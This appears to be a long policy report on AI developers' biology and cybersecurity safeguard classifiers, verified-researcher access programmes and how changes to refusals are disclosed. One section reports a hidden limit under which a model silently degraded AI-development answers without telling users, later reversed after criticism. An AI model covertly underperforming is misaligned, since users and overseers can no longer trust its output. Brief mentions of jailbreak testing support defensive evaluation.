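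A percentage cut in fallbacks can also differ from the cut in the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless requests that the classifier wrongly blocks. Suppose 100 biology requests fall back, including 10 dual-use requests that Anthropic means to block. After the company retrains the classifier, only 15 of the same requests fall back. If those 15 include all 10 dual-use requests, false positives have dropped from 90 to 5, or by 94%. If the classifier now lets all 10 dual-use requests through, false positives have dropped from 90 to 15, or by 83%. Anthropic could report an 85% cut in fallbacks in both cases.

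This problem affects Anthropic's cybersecurity figure, which the company described in one passage as 60% fewer false positives and in another as around 60% fewer interventions. Anthropic attributed part of the improvement to a new rule that lets Fable 5.1 search for software vulnerabilities. Under the old rule, the classifier was meant to block such searches, so by Anthropic's own definition those blocks were not false positives. Part of the reduction therefore came from permitting more requests rather than from making fewer mistakes.

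Changes in who uses a model can also distort the numbers. If frustrated biologists stop using it, its biology fallbacks will drop even if the classifier stays the same. Anthropic could avoid this by running the old and new classifiers on the same requests. Its August figure may come from such a comparison, since the company says the figure comes from testing.

If the August and November measurements were comparable, the 40% cut in biology blocks with Fable 5.2 would leave about 9 for every 100 there were at launch. Help Net Security also reported that cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and all blocks by about 55%. If almost all blocks were in these two subjects, biology accounted for roughly a quarter of the blocks on Fable 5.1.

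The remaining safeguards seem to lower performance only slightly across science as a whole. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic reports 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, the version with fewer restrictions, and says that such gaps reflect tasks where the safeguards intervene. That is little help to someone who designs proteins, because Fable still blocks most biology research. Anthropic reports a protein design score only for Mythos 5.2.

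### Why a loss of protection is hard to see

A fall in fallbacks can hide a loss of protection, as this invented example shows. Suppose a model receives one million biology requests, of which 10 are harmful. The old classifier blocks 20% of the harmless requests and 9 of the 10 harmful ones. The developer then introduces a new classifier that reduces the total number of blocks by 85%. The table compares two possible new classifiers, one that protects as well as the old one and one that protects much less well.

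| | Old classifier | New classifier, same protection | New classifier, less protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests blocked | 199,998 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Harmful requests blocked | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| Total blocks | 200,007 | 30,009 | 30,004 |
| Fall in total blocks | | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 3% | 3% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 10% | 60% |

The less protective classifier lets through six harmful requests instead of one, but the total number of blocks differs by only five in about 30,000. A developer watching ordinary traffic would see the gain in usefulness almost at once but would have no realistic chance of noticing the loss of protection.

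Ordinary traffic also has no labels showing which requests are harmful. A user whose harmless question is blocked by a classifier sees a notice and may complain, but if the classifier lets through a harmful request disguised as homework, the exchange looks like homework and the sender has no reason to report the error. A developer could therefore receive fewer complaints every week while its protection got worse.

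The less protective classifier avoids about 170,000 mistaken blocks, but its five extra harmful answers could easily do more damage than those blocks would. If answering a harmful request does a million times as much damage as blocking a harmless one, the five answers do as much damage as five million mistaken blocks. The developer should then reject the less protective classifier, even though nearly every user would prefer it to the old one.

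To measure false negatives, a developer has to send the classifier known harmful requests and count how many get through. More requests give a more precise estimate. If the classifier catches all of 300 independent test requests, the developer can be 95% confident that it would miss no more than about 1% of similar requests. But this result is weak evidence of how well the classifier would catch requests disguised in new ways, which real attackers keep trying.

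Anthropic's final check in August was presumably a test of this sort. In the announcement, the company gave no false negative rate for the old or new classifier and did not say how many harmful requests it had tried. "Generally trigger" could describe a classifier that catches 99% of them or one that catches 85%. Anthropic also stressed that its classifiers must resist jailbreaks, but it reported no jailbreak test results for the new one. Help Net Security relayed the company's statement that Fable 5.2's safeguards were as robust as Fable 5.1's.

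When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it disclosed more about cybersecurity than about biology. It reported that outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty (a scheme that rewards people for finding flaws) without producing a universal jailbreak (a method that works across many kinds of request). It added that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. An external partner also found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, even when the partner used 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. The biology part of the announcement contained no such figures, and a need for secrecy does not obviously explain the difference, because totals like these seem to give an attacker little help.

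### The dispute over the launch blocks

While Fable 5 was offline, Cremieux published a guest post by an anonymous biologist, *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, which argued in detail against the launch blocks. The biologist objected that the blocks stopped people from asking about their own health or undergraduate coursework, and feared that regulators would impose similar ones on every future model.

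In the post, the biologist mainly argues that all technology can be used for good or ill, so Anthropic should have to show that AI models offer an unusually bad balance of harm to benefit, and imagining a catastrophe is not enough. The biologist also argues that intelligence alone cannot speed up biology very much, because researchers still have to learn from slow experiments on living systems. The biologist therefore expects dangerous abilities to arrive gradually enough for society to respond as they appear.

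The system card for Fable 5 names tests on virology tasks and RNA sequence design, but these did not reassure the biologist, who, like other outsiders, could not see the inputs, the model's answers or how Anthropic graded them. The post therefore examines BioMysteryBench, a biology test that Anthropic had made available to outsiders, and lists apparent errors. For example, the data for one question about a human organ seemed to contain mouse genes.

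These errors are a reason to doubt that Anthropic was careful in one project, but they are weak evidence about its weapons tests, which different people may have designed and checked. The biologist concedes that the closed tests could be fine and that some of the listed errors may not be errors. Mechanize, which sells tests and training environments to AI developers, sponsored the post, and the post draws on essays by Mechanize's founders. None of this weakens the complaint about inspection, which resembles one outside reviewers later made about Mythos 5.1.

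Anthropic has not denied that the launch blocks stopped harmless questions, and it said in August that it had made them broad on purpose. It defended the risk assessment by citing its own capability tests and the US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment, which says that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. The threat assessment supports the claim that dangerous customers exist, but it does not show how much Fable 5 would help them. For that, Anthropic still relies on its own tests, which the public cannot examine.

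Anthropic also said in its defence that waiting for better safeguards would have delayed the model's general release "by weeks or months". This is plausible, since holding Fable 5 back until the August classifier was ready might have delayed it by about eight weeks for everyone, including programmers who never ask about biology. Biologists would have gained nothing from the delay, because their blocked questions went to Opus 4.8, which was Anthropic's most capable public model before Fable 5.

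Launching with broad blocks was therefore probably better for users than not launching, but critics can still ask why the blocks had to cover questions about caterpillars. Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to release models of this class to everyone, so it had two months to prepare exemptions for school biology before the June launch. Such exemptions look easier to write than rules that separate medicine from weapons research, although attackers would also try to disguise dangerous requests as schoolwork. Anthropic says only that the August revision took several weeks, not how much of that time went to the easier exemptions, so outsiders cannot tell whether a classifier that allowed school biology could have been ready by June.

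## Different rules for verified researchers

After Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology blocks in August 2026, the model still passed much professional research to Opus 5. Better classifiers can only partly help these researchers, because a vaccine developer and someone planning an attack might send the same dual-use question. Developers therefore run verified access programmes, in which they check the person as well as the question.

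OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes with different rules for verified biology researchers. OpenAI publishes much more about who can join. Anthropic promised access "in the coming weeks" and then took at least 12 weeks to open applications.

### From application to use

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is both an application form and a contract. Organisations apply, and the person who fills in the form needs a verifiable identity and affiliation, as well as the authority to act for the organisation. A doctoral student, for example, could not sign up a university on their own initiative.

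The applicant must also state a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. OpenAI accepts a broad range of purposes, including vaccine and drug development, public health, genomics, biosafety and supervised teaching. An approved customer may use the programme only for the activities in its application, and must tell OpenAI about any material change to the information it gave. A company that joined to develop diagnostic tests and then moved into vaccine design would need to report the change.

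Much of the contract concerns people inside the organisation. OpenAI asks about channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, and background checks where appropriate. It also asks for a named person who watches for insider threats and oversees use of the programme.

Approved users get more help, but some restrictions remain. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a related scheme in which models give more detailed answers in dual-use areas but still refuse content associated with weaponization. Anthropic's equivalent, the Life Sciences Verification Program (LSVP), gives scientists a Mythos model, the less restricted counterpart of Fable. Anthropic says it designed the programme's biology safeguards for professional research and development, and that all its other safeguards stay in place.

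Verified users can get very different levels of access depending on their tier, as Anthropic's separate cybersecurity programme shows. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 attempted ten simulated cyber operations five times each. Without verified access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. In the tier for defensive work, they blocked 46 and the model completed the other four. In the tier for authorised attack simulations, they blocked none and the model completed 34. The defensive tier isn't meant for staging attacks, so the 46 blocks don't indicate a fault. But a security firm that knew only that it had been "verified" could badly misjudge what it could use the model for.

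Biologists may benefit more from the lighter safeguards than from the stronger model. On a protein design test, Anthropic reports 85.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 82.6% for the cheaper Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. If the gap is similarly small on other biology tasks, Anthropic could help many researchers by offering them Opus 5.5 with fewer blocks, as it already does in cybersecurity.

Verified users accept closer monitoring in return. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days to check for misuse, which may worry a drug company with unpublished molecules. Anthropic is developing a system that would store the data on infrastructure the customer controls. Until that system is ready, Anthropic lets some cybersecurity customers keep existing agreements under which it retains no data, but it mentions no such exception for life scientists using Mythos 5.2.

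OpenAI's biology customers must report any suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend or end access at its sole discretion, without a refund. It can also change the terms by posting a new version, and customers who keep using the programme accept the new terms.

### Entry criteria at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI offers three access routes. Selected institutions that already have a service agreement can apply for the special access scheme through their account representative. This seems to be the oldest route, since OpenAI links it to the safety report for ChatGPT agent, which launched in July 2025. The trusted access form is also open to organisations without an OpenAI account, and covers the company's mainline models. OpenAI directs organisations that need its "most bio-capable models" for frontier research to a separate application for GPT-Rosalind.

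The table compares the two OpenAI schemes for general-purpose models with Anthropic's programme, using the companies' announcements and terms.

| | OpenAI, special access | OpenAI, trusted access | Anthropic, LSVP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can join | Selected institutions with a service agreement | Vetted organisations, including new customers | Life scientists at vetted organisations |
| Published entry criteria | Biosafety and security controls, governance, intended use | Identity, affiliation, authority to apply, a purpose that fits the institution, further documents on request | No detailed list |
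| Countries | None specified | None specified | US organisations only, as of 1 September 2026 |
| Stated grounds for refusal | None | Inaccurate, misleading or incomplete information may prevent approval | None |

Applicants to OpenAI's trusted access scheme can prepare most of the evidence in advance, but applicants to Anthropic's programme have much less information to work from. It is unclear even whether researchers can join without an institution. In September, Anthropic wrote that it would offer Mythos 5.1 to vetted "individuals and organizations", but it describes Mythos 5.2 as available to vetted organisations.

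In these documents, neither company says how long a decision on a biology application takes or describes an appeal. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic aims to answer applications for the defensive tier of its cybersecurity programme within a few days. Reviews for the attack-simulation tier may take a few weeks, and qualifying organisations get defensive access while they wait. Some individual researchers with a record of reporting vulnerabilities can also join the defensive tier. Publishing an estimated waiting time for biology applications would not help an attacker, although those applications may be harder to judge.

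Chemists have a less certain route to verified access than biologists. In an announcement about support for scientists, Anthropic wrote that researchers in both biology and chemistry would "still be limited to our Opus-class models" for now, but it described the access programme as one for life sciences professionals. A chemist who designs medicines would probably qualify, but one who studies the toxicity of industrial solvents might not. OpenAI's list of approved uses also leans towards biology and medicine.

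### Anthropic's promised and actual dates

Anthropic gave several public indications of when biologists would get access to its strongest models, none of them with a date.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic said | Days since the first promise |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Some biomedical researchers could join an access programme "in the coming weeks" | 0 |
| 7 August | It committed to an access programme but gave no date | 59 |
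| 1 September | It had enrolled the first participants and expected to open enrolment "soon" | 84 |
| 9 November | It released Mythos 5.2, for which life scientists can apply through the LSVP | 153 |

Applications therefore opened between 12 and 22 weeks after the June promise. Anthropic arguably kept that promise by 1 September, since it had spoken of "some" researchers and had enrolled some by then. At about that time, R&D World described the programme as invitation-only and for selected US organisations. A laboratory without an invitation had to wait for applications to open, and then for Anthropic's decision.

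A few biologists had access to Mythos 5 from the start. On 11 June the health-industry site HLTH (2026) reported that the model was available to selected biology researchers and to participants in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's cybersecurity partnership. The export control order interrupted their access a day later, and Anthropic later restored it for a set of government-approved US organisations.

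The suspension explains less than three weeks of the delay. The need for government approval may explain more, because Anthropic developed the LSVP with the US government and was still coordinating with it in September over who else could use Mythos 5.1. Anthropic may also have underestimated the work of vetting scientists. It kept using open-ended language about the access programme. *Claude accelerates protein design* calls the programme "one of our highest priorities" and says Anthropic expects to share more "soon".

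During the wait, researchers whose work fitted Anthropic's grant scheme for rare disease research had another option. The scheme took applications until 2 August, and Anthropic told applicants that projects likely to trigger its biology classifiers "may be eligible for exemptions".

Anthropic also offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists worldwide. Applicants had to be principal investigators or equivalent at an academic or non-profit institution and complete a verification form. Biologists who passed this check still could not use Fable for their research. The check establishes who someone is and where they work, which may be enough for a discount, but it provides little information about what they plan to do with a virus.

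### The NTI framework

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has published a more systematic way to decide who should get access. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) draws on interviews with tool developers, funders and biosecurity experts, and on a September 2025 workshop. It covers specialised models trained on biological data, such as those that design proteins, not general chatbots.

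In the framework, the strictness of the checks depends on how dangerous the tool is and how much of it the user receives. Someone who downloads the full model can remove its safeguards and pass it on, and the developer cannot take it back. The developer can still oversee people who use the model through an application programming interface (API), which keeps the model on the developer's servers.

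| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | Trained on varied protein or genetic sequences, but never validated by experiment | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a gene therapy virus that evade existing immunity | Legitimate users with a reason to access the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
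| 4, high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs the tool | Legitimate users with a reason to access the tool |

Carter and Butchello suggest ways to verify each kind of user. To verify that a user is identifiable and legitimate, a developer could check an email address or phone number automatically and confirm a link to a relevant institution or group. To verify a reason for access, it could make a video call or inspect a government ID, then look for publications, conference talks or an employer with a relevant mission. To verify a specific project, it could examine grant documents or contact a colleague who knows the plans.

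Google DeepMind already gives different users different levels of access to AlphaFold 3, its model for predicting protein structures. Anyone can use a version through an API, while people who show an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the model itself. This is only a partial parallel to a biosecurity programme, because a company may limit downloads to protect its business as well as to prevent misuse.

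Claude and ChatGPT also stay on their developers' servers. If the developers applied NTI's table to them, even high-risk biology would require a reason for access but not proof of a specific project. OpenAI asks for more, since it approves particular uses and examines controls against insider threats. The extra caution is defensible because a specialised tool may help with one step, such as designing a protein, whereas a general-purpose model can also help plan the work and troubleshoot experiments.

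Companies that make DNA to order offer a precedent for stricter checks. When a customer orders a sequence resembling part of a pathogen or toxin, these companies often ask for signed approval from the biosafety officer at the customer's institution. Unlike an AI model, they supply physical material.

The framework is weakest at the step that assigns each tool a risk level. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that the field has no established best practice for this and that many developers lack the expertise for a full assessment. Two developers could assign similar tools different risk levels and so apply different checks to the same scientist.

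A developer could also apply access controls to individual answers instead of whole models. It would sort dual-use answers by field and release them only to users verified for that field. A vaccine laboratory might get detailed help with virology but be treated like the general public when it asked about nerve agents. This would make a stolen account less useful to an attacker while giving honest users the help they need. However, it would require a classifier that reliably sorts requests, including those that span several fields. Access programmes exist partly because of the weaknesses of classifiers.

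### Small laboratories and poorer countries

Legitimacy checks tend to favour people at well-known institutions. Carter and Butchello report that fair access was a central concern among their interviewees, and warn of a bias against newer and less wealthy organisations, particularly in the Global South. A new start-up may have no publications, and a provincial university may have no website that a reviewer abroad can easily assess.

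OpenAI's security requirements add to this problem. A large drug company probably already reviews who has access to its systems and divides sensitive duties among its staff. A laboratory of four people can hardly do the same, and may have nobody free to lead its work on insider threats. The customer must also cover certain third-party claims, including legal fees, if someone uses its access in breach of the terms. A small non-profit may be unable to accept that risk.

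A laboratory may be ineligible because of its location. On 1 September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to US organisations, although Anthropic said it was working with the government to include international partners as quickly as possible. The company had already announced that it would expand Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, so it was including foreign partners in cybersecurity before those in biology.

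A research group without access could be at a disadvantage. In September, Anthropic reported that nearly half of the proteins Mythos 5.1 designed to attach to 12 biological targets did so in laboratory tests, compared with a typical rate of 10–15%. A group with that model might need to make and test far fewer designs than a rival without it.

Supporters of managed access reply that letting anyone download a model may be no fairer. Carter and Butchello point out that a free download is of little use to a laboratory without the computers or expertise to run the model, and that an easy-to-use API can reach more people. Their interviewees suggested flexible criteria, a human reviewer in place of purely automated checks, and free or low-cost access for legitimate users.

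These replies are persuasive for specialised tools that a developer might otherwise release as an unrestricted download. They are weaker for Claude and ChatGPT, which people can already use without running the models on their own computers. For these models, the flexible criteria matter most. A developer could accept a reference from a known scientist in place of a famous employer, or let a small laboratory rely on a nearby university's security oversight. Both would take more staff time per applicant, and Carter and Butchello warn that even simple checks can be hard to sustain for institutions with few resources. OpenAI and Anthropic have far more money than the academic groups behind many biological tools, so cost is a poor reason for them not to offer these options.

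### Misuse by verified users

Verification establishes that a person is a scientist, but a scientist can still intend harm. This problem is especially serious for state weapons programmes, the threat Anthropic cited when it blocked most biology in June. Such a programme may employ researchers with real degrees and publications, who could pass many checks that a self-taught enthusiast would fail. Outsiders can also steal an honest user's login.

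Suppose, as an invented example, that one in 10,000 people seeking advanced help with virology intends harm, and that a harmful answer does 100,000 times as much damage as blocking a harmless request. The developer should then block anyone whose chance of intending harm is above about one in 100,000. That includes an unverified member of the public, so people who pass the checks would have to be at least about ten times less likely to intend harm.

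Now suppose that 80% of honest applicants pass verification. If 2% of malicious applicants also pass, about one verified user in 400,000 intends harm, and the developer should answer. If 20% of malicious applicants pass, about one in 40,000 does, and the developer should keep blocking verified users. On these assumptions, verification must stop at least 92% of malicious applicants to justify answering verified users. Nobody knows the true figures, and the malicious applicants who get through may be the most skilled and therefore the most dangerous.

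This is why programmes do not rely on the entry check alone. OpenAI's continued block on weaponization limits what a malicious user can obtain, and its rules on insider threats involve the institution in catching one. Developers can also monitor verified users. Carter and Butchello note that even a simple count of someone's queries can reveal unusual use, and some of their participants suggested involving law enforcement when warranted. A stolen account that suddenly sends thousands of questions about an unfamiliar pathogen should stand out, but a patient insider whose questions resemble their normal work would be much harder to spot.

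### Developers as gatekeepers of research

When the strongest models are available only through these programmes, the companies running the programmes influence which research goes faster. OpenAI decides which uses to approve, and its contract lets it withdraw access whenever it considers that necessary for safety, security or its business. Unlike a university ethics board, which also restricts research, OpenAI sells the models it controls access to.

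Anthropic has a further conflict of interest because it has started doing biology itself, so applicants who describe their projects to it could be describing them to a competitor. Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic unveils ‘Claude Science’ for scientific research* (2026) reports that the company is launching its own pre-clinical drug programmes, which cover the work before trials in people. It has also set up a laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area and bought Coefficient Bio for about $400 million in stock, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026).

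Anthropic's drug work has limited overlap with the drug industry for now. The company says its drug programmes focus on neglected diseases that traditional companies may not find attractive, and a spokesperson said the laboratory is not specifically for drug discovery. Universities and charities that study the same diseases overlap more with Anthropic, and they have fewer resources to challenge a rejection. Anthropic could reduce the conflict by keeping the staff who review applications separate from those who choose its drug projects.

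The US government's involvement gives someone outside the company a say, but officials may favour domestic organisations for reasons unrelated to an applicant's honesty, so the decisions may not be fairer to scientists. Carter and Butchello instead recommend that platforms offering biological tools use "transparent, defensible, and consistently applied criteria". They also favour shared platforms that would manage access for many developers. Scientists could then prove their identity once and use several companies' models, and a body that sold no models would have less reason to turn away a competitor. Each developer would still have to decide how far to trust the platform's checks, because a dishonest user who passed them could misuse its model.

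## Where developers announce changes to refusals

Scientists waiting for a model to answer more of their questions depend on its developer to announce when it does. Developers record changes in usage policies, behaviour specifications, safety frameworks, system cards, release notes and help pages. They also send messages to users whose requests they block, and codes to software developers. Some of these records carry exact dates and stay in public archives for years, while others are visible only to the person whose request was blocked.

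### Usage policies

Anthropic gives formal notice when it changes its usage policy. It announced the August 2025 revision 31 days before it took effect, citing user feedback, product changes, regulatory developments and its own enforcement priorities. It published its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) on 8 October, and the new rules took effect on 12 November. The company said it updates the policy every year and that this version drew on misuse it had seen in influence operations, weapons development and surveillance.

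Readers can compare each new version of a policy with the archived one before it. The Verge did this in 2025 and found a change to Anthropic's weapons rules that the company's announcement didn't mention (*Anthropic has new rules for a more dangerous AI landscape*, 2025). The old policy banned work on weapons in general terms, while the new one specifically named high-yield explosives and biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons.

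Anthropic described its announcement as a summary of "some of the changes". The old ban presumably covered biological weapons already, so the edit may have made little practical difference. But a toxicologist who read only the announcement would have missed the change most relevant to their field.

Anthropic added classifiers to block help with these weapons in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, but it didn't name the weapons in this clause until three months later. Anyone relying on the usage policy to learn about stricter refusals would have found out after users had already encountered them.

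### Behaviour specifications

OpenAI publishes the source text of its Model Spec on GitHub, a site where programmers share files and track edits. According to OpenAI's description, the repository holds every released version starting with the second, dated 12 February 2025. Anyone can compare two versions line by line.

OpenAI also summarises the main edits to the Spec in its *Model Release Notes*. On 12 September 2025 it announced there that it had changed the Spec's refusal style to "safe completion", in which a model gives as much help as it safely can instead of just declining. A student who asks about a hazardous reaction might get the general chemistry without the practical details. OpenAI said this should make answers near safety boundaries more helpful and transparent. It listed the change last of five "additional highlights", below edits on personality and confidentiality, so a reader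 could easily have missed it.

OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe model behaviour up to three months ahead, and says that training may lag behind the text. A new version may therefore give users early warning of a change in a model's behaviour, but it does not show when the change will happen.

OpenAI also says that the Spec describes the model, not the whole product, and leaves out some internal policy distinctions. The company could therefore retrain a biology classifier without editing the Spec, just as Anthropic could without revising Claude's constitution.

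### Safety frameworks and the February 2026 rewrite

Some safety frameworks include rules for amending them. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's framework, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic promised to publish new text before it took effect and to record the differences in a change log. It did not set a minimum notice period or promise to consult the public.

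OpenAI's promise to acknowledge an adjustment publicly is narrower, because it covers only changes made in response to a competitor's release.

Anthropic made its largest published change to its criteria in version 3.0 of its framework, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and kept only its commitment to delay when it leads its competitors.

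The condition about competitors suggests another reason for the change, besides Anthropic's stated objection to rigid lists of controls. If Anthropic paused alone, other companies might release equally dangerous models anyway, and the pause would achieve little. But the commitment therefore lapses when the race is close, which is also when a company is under the most pressure to cut corners.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, called the change "a strategic announcement to show that they're open for business". She said Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used for marketing. She also argued that, since its first framework, the company had focused on possible future catastrophes and neglected harm from current systems, such as ordinary chatbot errors.

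Anthropic published both versions of the framework, so outsiders can verify what the company gave up in the rewrite, though the text does not establish its motive. Biologists could not learn from the rewrite which questions Claude would answer.

### System cards and the hidden limit in Fable 5

A system card describes a model's safeguards at release, sometimes in more detail than the launch announcement. When Anthropic announced Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it described classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). It said it would tell users whenever one of these classifiers sent a request to Opus 4.8. The announcement did not mention the limit on AI-development work that soon angered researchers.

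Anthropic disclosed that limit in the system card. Silicon Canals reported that the limit covered work such as preparing training data, building systems that train a model across many computers, and writing software for certain unusual chips. For these requests, Anthropic would reduce the quality of Fable 5's answers instead of switching to Opus 4.8. Anthropic wrote in the card that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user", and contrasted them with the visible ones for biology and chemistry.

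According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic defended enforcing the restriction this way by saying it avoided helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms". The argument has some logic, since a visible block shows a competitor which requests to reword.

Without a notice, honest users cannot tell whether the model is incapable or Anthropic has restricted it, so they don't know to try another model or report a mistake.

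Other critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that the company with the best model should stop using it for frontier AI work and let everyone else have access. Fortune (2026) reported his criticism and Anthropic's promise, made on 10 June, to change its approach. Starting that week, flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and software developers would receive a reason for each refusal.

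Anthropic also apologised, telling WIRED that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) welcomed the visible notices but thought the company should drop the whole category of refusals.

Anthropic kept the promise, according to its help page, which in October included AI development among the areas where the company's checks are "intended to visibly fall back". It is unclear whether Anthropic made the change in the promised week, because it took Fable 5 offline on 12 June.

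Outside researchers would have difficulty confirming that Anthropic no longer silently weakens any of Fable 5's answers. They could send some AI-development requests and see whether the notice appeared. They would also have to compare Fable 5's answers with those of the same model without the limit, but the public cannot use that version.

### Release notes and help pages

Developers can use release notes to record changes too small for a system card. On 6 June 2025, OpenAI announced in its release notes that it was withdrawing a version of its o4-mini model, deployed less than a week earlier, because its automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. OpenAI did not say in the one-sentence entry what kind of content the system had flagged.

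OpenAI has also used the notes to admit a mistake. In an entry dated 4 February 2026, it explained that on 10 January it had reduced how long GPT-5.2 spent thinking before it answered. It had meant to change two settings but accidentally lowered a third, which it then restored. Users of that setting had received less thinking time for 25 days. Although the entry was late, it let them work out which of their results the error might have affected.

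None of OpenAI's entries in these notes between mid-May 2025 and mid-August 2026 describes a change to blocks on biology or chemistry questions. The company may have made no such changes, described them in system cards, or made them without announcing them. A biologist can't tell which from the notes, because OpenAI does not say that it will record every change to its safeguards.

OpenAI's *Changelog*, a separate list for software developers, does include a change to specialised access. On 7 August 2026, the company recorded two new tiers for approved cybersecurity defenders, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. It could record a new access tier for biologists in the same format.

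Developers give much more notice when they withdraw a product than when they change a classifier. In May 2026, OpenAI said it would retire its o3 model from ChatGPT after 90 days. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it promised to communicate changes to subscription access "ahead of time", but made no such promise about changes to the safeguards. If a classifier starts blocking a virologist's questions, the effect can be much the same as losing the model.

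Help pages are easier to find than system cards, but developers often overwrite them. In late October, 11 weeks after the biology classifier update, Anthropic's page on Fable 5 still listed the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services as "to follow". A laboratory that used Claude through one of these services could not tell whether the update had yet to reach the service or the page was out of date.

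Other parts of the same page were also out of date. Anthropic still wrote that it planned "to consider ways" to open access for biology research, although it had enrolled the first participants in its access programme by 1 September. The date beside the classifier update applies only to that update, so readers could easily mistake older text for current.

In early July 2026, OpenAI's help page on special access for life scientists showed no calendar date, only the words "Updated: 20 days ago". A reader could work out that someone had edited the page in mid-June. But the page had no change log or link to an earlier version, so the reader couldn't tell whether the edit changed the entry conditions or corrected a spelling mistake. Anyone who saved a copy without noting the day would lose even the approximate date. OpenAI puts the same kind of label on its release notes, where it matters less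 because each entry has its own date.

### Messages and refusal codes

Users get the quickest notice from the message they see when a request is blocked. But neither the message in Claude's apps nor the refusal code that software developers receive includes a version number for the classifier, so users cannot tell whether the rules have changed since their last attempt.

A company that stores these codes can keep its own record of changes to refusals. If its "bio" refusals fell from 200 a day to 30 on the same mix of questions, the company could infer that Anthropic had changed the classifier, and on roughly which day. But it would not learn why, and other customers would not see its data.

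ChatGPT users may have to ask for similar information. In October 2025, OpenAI said it would switch conversations showing signs of acute distress from certain other models to GPT-5 Instant, and that ChatGPT would say which model was active "when asked". This rule concerned mental health, not biology, but it shows a weakness of disclosure on request, since users must suspect a switch before they know to ask.

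### What the transparency index measured

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, is the broadest comparison of what AI developers disclose. Researchers score each company out of 100 against a list of indicators. The original 2023 indicators included whether a company published a usage policy, explained how it enforced the policy, and kept a change log for its model. In 2025 the researchers revised the indicators for the first time and raised the standard for some disclosures.

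The researchers scored 13 companies. IBM came first with 95, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, shared last place with 14. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba scored 32 and 26. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, finished in the middle. The researchers suggest that these five want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but have little incentive to lead.

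Companies' average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford University (2025). This is weak evidence that companies became more secretive, partly because the researchers used stricter criteria in 2025. They also added xAI, Midjourney, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which all scored poorly. Without those four, the 2025 average would have been about 48.

A company's total score is also a poor guide to how well it announces changes to refusals, because the index covers everything from training data to a model's effects on society. A company could score well overall and still publish nothing about its classifiers. The researchers found that companies were especially opaque about how people use their models after release and with what impact. That area would include how often a classifier blocks legitimate scientists.

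### Changes between model releases

The table compares the main records that Anthropic and OpenAI keep. The entry on advance notice for Anthropic's safety framework follows its 2024 rules.

| Developer and record | Date shown | Old versions | Notice before a change | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, usage policy | Effective date | Archived | 31 days in 2025, 35 days in 2026 | Yes, in a summary that may omit some changes |
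| Anthropic, safety framework | Effective date and version number | Differences listed in a change log | New text published first, with no minimum period | Yes |
| Anthropic, system cards | Date of the model's release | A separate card for each release | None | Yes, often in detail |
| Anthropic, help page on Fable 5 | Date of the biology classifier update | None linked | None for the August update | None for the August update |
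| Anthropic, messages and refusal codes | Time of the block | None | None | Type of classifier only |
| OpenAI, Model Spec | Date of each version | Archived since February 2025 | No fixed period | Brief |
| OpenAI, model release notes | Date of each entry | Earlier entries remain | Up to 90 days for retiring a model | Usually brief |
| OpenAI, life science help page | Days since the last edit | None linked | None | None |

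Both companies keep their best records for documents that rarely change. Classifiers can change at any time, and neither company commits in these records to logging each change. On a page about its voluntary commitments, Anthropic says it regularly updates its detection methods, "including classifiers", in response to how people use its models. The help page gives a date for one update to one classifier.

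Anthropic chose to publish that date and the fuller announcement of 7 August. It could have retrained the classifier without telling anyone and without changing its usage policy, Claude's constitution, its safety framework or the system card for Fable 5. Users could then have detected the change only from which requests were blocked.

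## How outsiders measure changes after release

Outsiders can detect an unannounced change to a refusal policy by sending a model the same questions on different dates and comparing how often it refuses. They can do this with ordinary access to the model and without the developer's cooperation. Real changes are hard to distinguish from random variation, because a model may refuse a question once and answer it a minute later.

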